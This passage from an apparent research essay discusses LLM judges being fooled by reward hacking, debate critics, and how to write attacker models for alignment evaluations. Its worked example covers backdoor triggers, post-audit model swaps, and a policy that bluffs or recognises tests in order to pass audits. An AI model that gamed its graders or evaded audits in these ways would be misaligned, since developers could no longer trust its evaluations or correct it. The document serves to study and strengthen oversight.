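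The 90 per cent figures are for attackers allowed hundreds of tries, while the median success rate for a single string was 30 per cent. The third row is closer to a real attack, because a policy normally submits some kind of solution. *AdvJudge-Zero* treats the policy as the attacker, but outsiders can attack judges too. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an outside attacker who controls a single candidate response, doesn't know the competing responses, and designs the attack against stand-ins for them.

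Defences worked better against known attacks than against new ones. Zhao and colleagues retrained a judge on 20,000 empty openings marked as wrong, which brought its error rate on their ten responses close to zero. Li, Wu and Liu's new strings still worked against that type of judge 2 to 10 per cent of the time. When Li, Wu and Liu retrained another judge, Qwen3-30B, on the strings they had found, none of the 20 training runs with it collapsed. But reward hacking persisted both with a 7-billion-parameter policy and with a different judge.

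### A critic trained to win

These judges had no critic to help them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether one would help, using mathematics problems with known answers. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both proposer and critic, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge never saw the answers, which the researchers used only to measure its performance.

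Without a critic, the policy soon learned to fool the judge, and the policy's accuracy fell as its reward rose. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with a critic, 72.6 per cent without one, and 77.3 per cent with training on the known answers. Weakening the judge further let the policy fool it faster, but an extra round in which the proposer answered the critic offset this.

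In early runs the critic also became an attacker, making its objections longer and longer until it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues solved this with a limit of up to 150 words. They think that without some such restriction, debate training probably leads to fooling the judge by default. The limit restricts what the critic can submit rather than what it can compute, and it also prevents an honest critic from fully explaining a subtle error.

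It may matter whether the judge is a person. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the difference described in its title. It also cites theoretical work showing that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggesting that a diverse panel of judges might reduce this risk.

### Measuring a real critic

Some of the theorists' assumptions do fit real critics. Kenton and colleagues' proposer and critic share the same weights, so neither has a built-in advantage in ability. Some evidence also suggests that lying is harder than arguing honestly. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued most persuasively for positions they believed, although they could produce more elaborate and higher-quality arguments for positions they didn't believe.

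A limit on the critic's computing power fits present systems less well, because no realistic limit would exclude an attacker who fools the judge by submitting a single colon. The attacks that have worked on AI judges exploited the judge's errors, and in 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed debate with a judge who is wrong about some questions as an open problem. For now, the judge's error rate and the number of attempts the attacker gets probably matter more than whether the critic runs in polynomial time. Computing power could matter more once judges stop making such simple mistakes.

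Researchers could test whether extra computing power helps the dishonest debater more than the honest one by giving both debaters equally more attempts at each argument, having the judge choose the best, and measuring how well the judge's verdicts match the truth. Kenton and colleagues use a suitable measure, a correlation that is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who does no better than chance. If the correlation fell as the number of attempts grew, the extra computing power would be helping the dishonest debater more.

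Researchers could test for obfuscation by comparing the computing power needed to produce a flawed argument with that needed to find the flaw, for arguments of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. If the computing power needed to find the flaw grew much faster, an honest critic with the same computing power as a dishonest one would eventually lose. Researchers couldn't plant the flaws, because an obfuscated flaw is one that its author can't locate either. They could instead let a model write false mathematical arguments, then use a proof checker to find where each one fails.

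Stability needs more careful measurement, because random errors make an argument look more stable than it is. If each of the 99 papers had an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a two-thirds majority would almost never change, which would suggest that $\rho$ is close to zero. Its true value is 4, because the definition allows the worst possible combination of errors. Researchers would have to search for that combination, or calculate it when they know the rule that links the subclaims to the conclusion.

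The developer of the weekly-trained assistant has no proof checker for most of what its critic judges. The developer could mix in questions that look like the rest but have known answers, and check the critic's grades against those answers after each week's training. If the grades on those questions rose while the assistant's answers got worse, the developer would know that the assistant had learned to fool its critic.

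## What alignment evaluations lose without an attacker model, and how to write one

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model has goals or habits that its developer didn't intend, or whether the developer would notice if it did. The results are usually numbers, such as a critic's error rate or the share of backdoors that an audit finds. Their meaning depends on who or what might have been working against the test, which evaluators often don't specify. Without that information, readers can't tell exactly what the evaluators are claiming, compare results, distinguish a secure system from a weak attack, or judge when a result no longer applies.

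### A claim with two meanings

In 2026 one research team defeated another team's method for detecting malicious fine-tuning, then learned that the method's designers had assumed an attacker who supplies training data but has no access to the weights. A company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data could still use the method, but a bank that downloads a finished model from a stranger could not rely on it. The description "detects malicious fine-tuning" could reassure both equally because it doesn't specify the attacker.

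*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, describes a similar problem with contamination, which occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data. Some detection methods search the training data, while others examine only the model's answers. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore want evaluators who find no contamination to state which method they used and what data it could access.

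Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies don't normally state their safety claims in a standard form that an outsider could prove right or wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closer to this by dividing the case about misalignment into eight numbered claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist without the company knowing, and another is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. A reader can therefore accept that training probably hasn't gone badly wrong by accident and still doubt that the company would catch a dishonest engineer. The report also claims that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, which at least gives critics a specific claim to dispute.

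### Success rates that nobody can compare

Ulurmak and Kurban also looked at studies of jailbreaks, but decided not to compare the published success rates of multi-turn attacks because the studies had used different harmful requests, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules. In their view, leaving out any of these details can make success rates that measure different things look comparable.

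They want researchers to choose the number of attempts before the evaluation and to report results for several different numbers. Choosing afterwards lets a developer pick whichever number favours its product. Suppose that 5 per cent of prompts always get past defence A and the rest never do, while every prompt has a 1 per cent chance of getting past defence B on each independent attempt. With one attempt per prompt, attackers succeed on 5 per cent of prompts against A and 1 per cent against B. With five attempts the two defences are about equal, and with 100 attempts B fails on 63 per cent of prompts while A still fails on 5 per cent. B's developer could therefore truthfully claim the better defence by reporting the result for one attempt, and A's developer could do the same with the result for 100.

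A shared protocol makes some comparisons possible. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited scoring flaws in 0.6 per cent of tasks, and a version trained further with reinforcement learning did so in 13.9 per cent. Both were tested under the same conditions, so the difference is some evidence that the extra training encouraged cheating. But it covers only one family of models and one set of tasks, so quoting the 23-fold increase alone would make it sound more general than it is.

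### Weak models and strong safeguards

Anthropic concluded in its August report that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 15, 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this conclusion for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

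The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but redacted nothing. The internal version contained examples that the public version leaves out, and these made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A model may do no harm in an evaluation because it has no harmful aims, because it lacks the ability, because a safeguard stops it, or because it has noticed the test. A harmless result alone therefore doesn't show that the safeguards work. A safety case that rests on lack of ability will weaken when the next model is more capable, even if the safeguards stay the same. An attacker model requires evaluators to state how capable an opponent they assume. They can then test the safeguards separately, for example by having a skilled person act as a misbehaving model.

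Limits on ability are also becoming harder to establish. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's report, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities without developing more hard tasks. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success.

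A model's failure at a task is weak evidence that it can't do the task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5 per cent of one type of software flaw in an early test. With better tools and instructions from other researchers, the same model exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. They conclude that evaluators can rule out misuse only if they are better than the attackers at getting a model to perform. Evaluators may have some advantages, such as access to versions without safety training, but these disappear if someone steals the weights.

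The problem is worse when a model recognizes that it is being tested. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being evaluated might weaken the alignment assessment.

### Results without an expiry date

Evaluations of AI models can become outdated before reviewers finish. METR published its misalignment review 97 days after the date that Anthropic's report covers, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) 113 days after that date. A developer that retrains its assistant every week would have released 16 versions by the time of the second review. In that review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

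A rating can also have been wrong from the start. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to block dangerous requests. The company hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and it retroactively changed its assessment of one chemical and biological risk. A requirement to show fresh evidence that the classifier was running might have revealed the gap, but an expiry date wouldn't have. The commentary also notes that Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", and that the company's best task-based tests of research ability had stopped distinguishing between models.

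Some evaluators state the period their claims cover. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from February 16 to March 16. In June, METR (2026) judged regular assessments of a whole company more promising than assessing each model once, at release. Regular assessments suit risks from inside a company because a model may do much of its work there before release.

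The date of an assessment still doesn't show how long its result will last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure. Cotra thinks it is hard to bound the risk confidently even a few months ahead. Evaluators who can't forecast when a result will go out of date can instead name an event that would make it so, such as the arrival of a new base model or the first successful attack of a certain kind.

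### What a written attacker leaves out

A written attacker model can also do harm, because evaluators may test only for the attacker it describes. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) unintentionally illustrates this. It recommends starting from the decision an evaluation is meant to inform, then describing the threat, working out which abilities the attacker would need, and setting a threshold for each. In its example, an official wants to know whether an AI system could help software developers attack critical infrastructure. The official is worried only about employees, so the evaluators leave out the ability to research a target from outside. This is sensible for employees who already know the network, but the test would give little warning about an outsider who uses AI to learn the same things.

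Gekker and colleagues admit that it is usually impossible to list every threat in advance, and recommend revising the list as the evaluation develops. Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic and expect evaluators to overlook some threats whatever they do, particularly when a model's abilities differ greatly from a person's.

The objection is a good reason to consider attackers beyond the written one, but a weaker reason to write nothing. Evaluators who don't describe an attacker still have to choose particular attacks, so their tests are just as narrow, and nobody else can see what they missed. In the infrastructure example, a critic can spot the missing outsider because Gekker and colleagues wrote down the assumption. Evaluators can also set aside some time for testers who haven't seen the attacker model and may try anything. Open-ended search is good at finding new failures but can't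 show how common they are, as Ulurmak and Kurban observe, so it should supplement tests that specify an attacker.

Another objection is that many failures involve no attacker. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of systems that predict the results of their own actions, describes a robot approaching a partly hidden obstacle. The robot loses track of the obstacle, predicts a clear path and can't stop in time. To test for this, an engineer needs to know the robot's speed, the delay in its brakes and how often objects block its view. Inventing an attacker who hides the obstacle would add nothing, and might lead the engineer to test unlikely arrangements of furniture and neglect the ordinary ones.

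The weekly-trained assistant can also go wrong without an attacker, so its developer should first measure how it changes when everybody votes honestly, then how much further an attacker can push it. Without this baseline, the developer might blame an attacker for damage that its own reward caused, or dismiss an attack as ordinary drift. Wang and colleagues also stress that investigators need to distinguish the two causes, although both can do damage by the same route.

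### A specification in ten parts

A basic attacker model covers the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. The specification below adds six more parts. The right-hand column lists the closest counterparts in other work, mostly NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks and Ulurmak and Kurban's two reporting lists, one for safety tests in general and one for defences.

| Part | What to state | Closest published counterpart |
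|---|---|---|
| Goal | The behaviour the attacker wants, and on which inputs | Ulurmak and Kurban: a definition of harmful behaviour |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the data, the model and the training process | NIST: white-box, gray-box and black-box attackers |
| Access by channel | What the attacker can change in the training data and in the reward, critique and optimization channels | NIST: control of data, parameters, inputs or source code |
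| Budget with unit | How much the attacker may change, spend or try | Ulurmak and Kurban: attempts, turns and a stopping rule |
| Timing | When the attacker can act, and who moves last | NIST: control during training, after release, or both |
| Adaptation to the defence | Whether the attacker knows the defence and can practise against it | Ulurmak and Kurban: whether the attack was adapted |
| Aversion to detection | What the attacker loses if caught | Aumann and Lindell: covert participants |
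| Success rule | How evaluators decide that the attacker has succeeded | Ulurmak and Kurban: a judge, and a rule for partial compliance |
| Evidence for each limit | Why the attacker can't exceed it | None in these lists |
| Expiry date | The date or event after which the claim lapses | Ulurmak and Kurban: the model version, but no date |

NIST's categories give researchers common names for attacks, but two papers can both describe a gray-box attacker who controls some training data even if one attacker controls a thousand times as much as the other. Ulurmak and Kurban's lists are closer to a form that an evaluator could fill in. Unlike the ten parts, they also cover a defence's side effects on honest users, such as slower answers and refusals of harmless requests. A developer should report these side effects alongside the attacker model, because an assistant that refuses everything would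 withstand most attackers.

Timing and adaptation need the most explanation, because small differences can decide who wins. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, proposes contests between a red team that poisons a model and a blue team that tries to detect or remove the poison. The blue team starts with the best existing methods and freezes them. The red team then gets more access in steps, until it succeeds:

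- It can insert large amounts of poisoned data at any point in training.
- It can practise against the frozen defence.
- It can inspect the model's weights partway through training.

If the red team wins, it freezes its attack and the blue team tries to improve the defence. The result shows which extra piece of access made the defence fail, so it is more informative than a single success rate.

Forethought also considers giving the blue team the last move, with plenty of computing power. Goldreich assumed that the attacker always moves second, but a developer can sometimes reverse the order, for example by retraining the model on clean data after the contractor's final delivery. Forethought wants researchers to test whether this would remove a backdoor that the developer hasn't found.

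Forethought also suggests that companies might keep the details of their audits from most staff, if practising against an audit turns out to give attackers a large advantage. This seems to conflict with Kerckhoffs's principle, but the specification can accommodate both. The developer can test against an attacker who knows the audit and one who doesn't, and give evidence that the audit has been kept secret, such as a log of everyone who has opened its code. A customer who distrusts the log can use the result for the attacker who knows the audit.

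A developer can support a limit on the attacker with a rule that the system enforces, a measured price, a recent attack-potential score or a convention among researchers. If it has only a convention, it should say so.

Evaluators should settle the success rule before anyone sees a result. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on thresholds while designing an evaluation, because disagreements then do much less damage than disagreements over whether a finished model has passed. For an attack on training, the rule also has to specify which version of the model counts. An attack that works on a half-trained checkpoint but disappears before release hasn't harmed any users, although the developer should still be concerned about it.

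### Four attackers on one assistant

Here is the specification for the weekly-trained assistant, with illustrative numbers and a fourth column for the policy.

| | Anonymous voter | Contractor | Engineer | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The assistant recommends one company's drug | The assistant recommends the contractor's paid service when writing software | The assistant misleads users when a trigger is present | A higher score; other goals only if there is evidence for them |
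| Knowledge | Public information and the assistant's replies | Its own tasks and checkers, but little else | Everything except random choices made after the labels arrive | Its prompts, files and tools, and public writing about training |
| Access by channel | Reward: prompts and votes, but not responses | Reward: tasks, checkers and what follows each action | All channels, including checkpoints | Its responses, and files in the contractor's environments |
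| Budget with unit | 1,000 votes a week, or 10% of votes on the topic | 5% of training episodes | Three weeks' work and enough processors to train a model | 1.6 million responses a week, and 10 nats |
| Timing | Every week, after trying the latest model | Before each delivery, or later if an environment contacts its servers | At any time, including between the last audit and release | At every update |
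| Adaptation to the defence | Learns by trial which votes count | Knows the acceptance checks from earlier deliveries | Can run the company's audits in private | Updates reinforce whatever the checker misses |
| Aversion to detection | Low: a ban costs $20 | High: it could lose several customers | High: a career, and perhaps prosecution | None by default |
| Success rule | At least 1% of answers about medicines wrongly favour the drug | At least 1% of software answers wrongly favour the service | The released model obeys the trigger in at least half of tries | At least 1% of answers bluff and earn more reward by it |
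| Evidence for each limit | Payment records and a test campaign by staff | The contract, training logs and blocked network access | Access logs, a second person's approval, and a check that the released weights are the audited ones | Sampling logs, file permissions, and tests with and without information about training |
| Expiry date | Three months, or any change to the voting rules | The next delivery | Three months, or any change in permissions | A new base model, reward or tool |

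Several entries depend on one another. The contractor's budget of 5 per cent of episodes holds only if its environments can't affect the rest of training, which requires the developer to block their access to outside servers. The voter's limit of 1,000 votes holds only if nobody can steal accounts. If the evidence no longer supports one limit, the developer has to check the others too.

Detection affects the policy only if it lowers the score, and penalizing what is detected may then backfire. Ulurmak and Kurban cite research on how monitoring degrades when training pressures a model to hide its reasoning about reward hacking. A developer that penalizes visible bluffing could end up with bluffing that is harder to see, so it should keep some checks that never affect the reward.

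The engineer's timing probably matters more than any other entry in that column. In Forethought's most secure category, a company would record all training data so that nobody could alter it unnoticed, audit the finished model, and prevent anyone from swapping it afterwards. Forethought suspects that leading companies currently have only the audits. If so, the engineer's easiest attack is to swap in a poisoned model after the audit, and better methods for detecting poisoned data would not stop it.

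The expiry dates apply to the limits on each attacker. A test of the finished assistant lasts only until the next weekly update.

### What a clean audit shows about each attacker

Suppose the developer is worried about drug companies. It asks this week's version of its assistant 2,940 questions about medicines and gives it 60 software tasks. Experts check all 3,000 answers and find none that misleads the user. The developer wants to announce that the assistant is free of manipulation.

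How much the result supports this depends on how likely a corrupted assistant would have been to pass. If a planted behaviour appears in 1 per cent of the answers where it could appear at all, and $m$ of the audit questions give it that opportunity, the chance of missing it is

$$0.99^m$$

provided that the answers are independent and the experts recognize every misleading one.

| Attacker | Questions on which the behaviour could appear | Chance that a corrupted assistant passes |
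|---|---|---|
| Voter | 2,940 | Less than one in a trillion |
| Contractor | 60 | 55% |
| Engineer | 0, because none contains the trigger | 100% |
| Policy, if it can't recognize a test | 3,000 | Less than one in a trillion |
| Policy, if it recognizes 99% of the questions as a test and answers those honestly | 30 | 74% |

For the voter, this is excellent evidence that no campaign has met the success rule so far. But perhaps nobody has tried one, so only the staff's test campaign can show whether the developer's filters would stop a campaign.

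The same result is weak evidence about the contractor. Adding 3,000 more questions about medicines wouldn't strengthen that evidence, but adding 240 software tasks would reduce the chance of missing the behaviour from 55 to 5 per cent. Those tasks should also resemble the contractor's environments, since an assistant may favour the paid service only when it has the tools it had in training.

If the attacker is the engineer, the developer learns nothing from the audit, and asking more questions won't help unless one happens to contain the trigger. The developer would learn more by comparing the released weights with the audited ones, which rules out a late swap, and by having someone other than the engineer check the record of how the audited model was made.

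The policy's row depends on whether the assistant can distinguish audit questions from users' questions, which the audit doesn't measure. If it can't, the developer has strong evidence that it seldom bluffs, but if it usually can, most of the 3,000 questions were wasted. The developer could mix audit questions with real traffic and check whether the assistant answers the two differently, or ask it to guess which are which. Poor guesses wouldn't prove that it can't distinguish them, because a model that adjusts its answers to pass the audit would also benefit from guessing badly.
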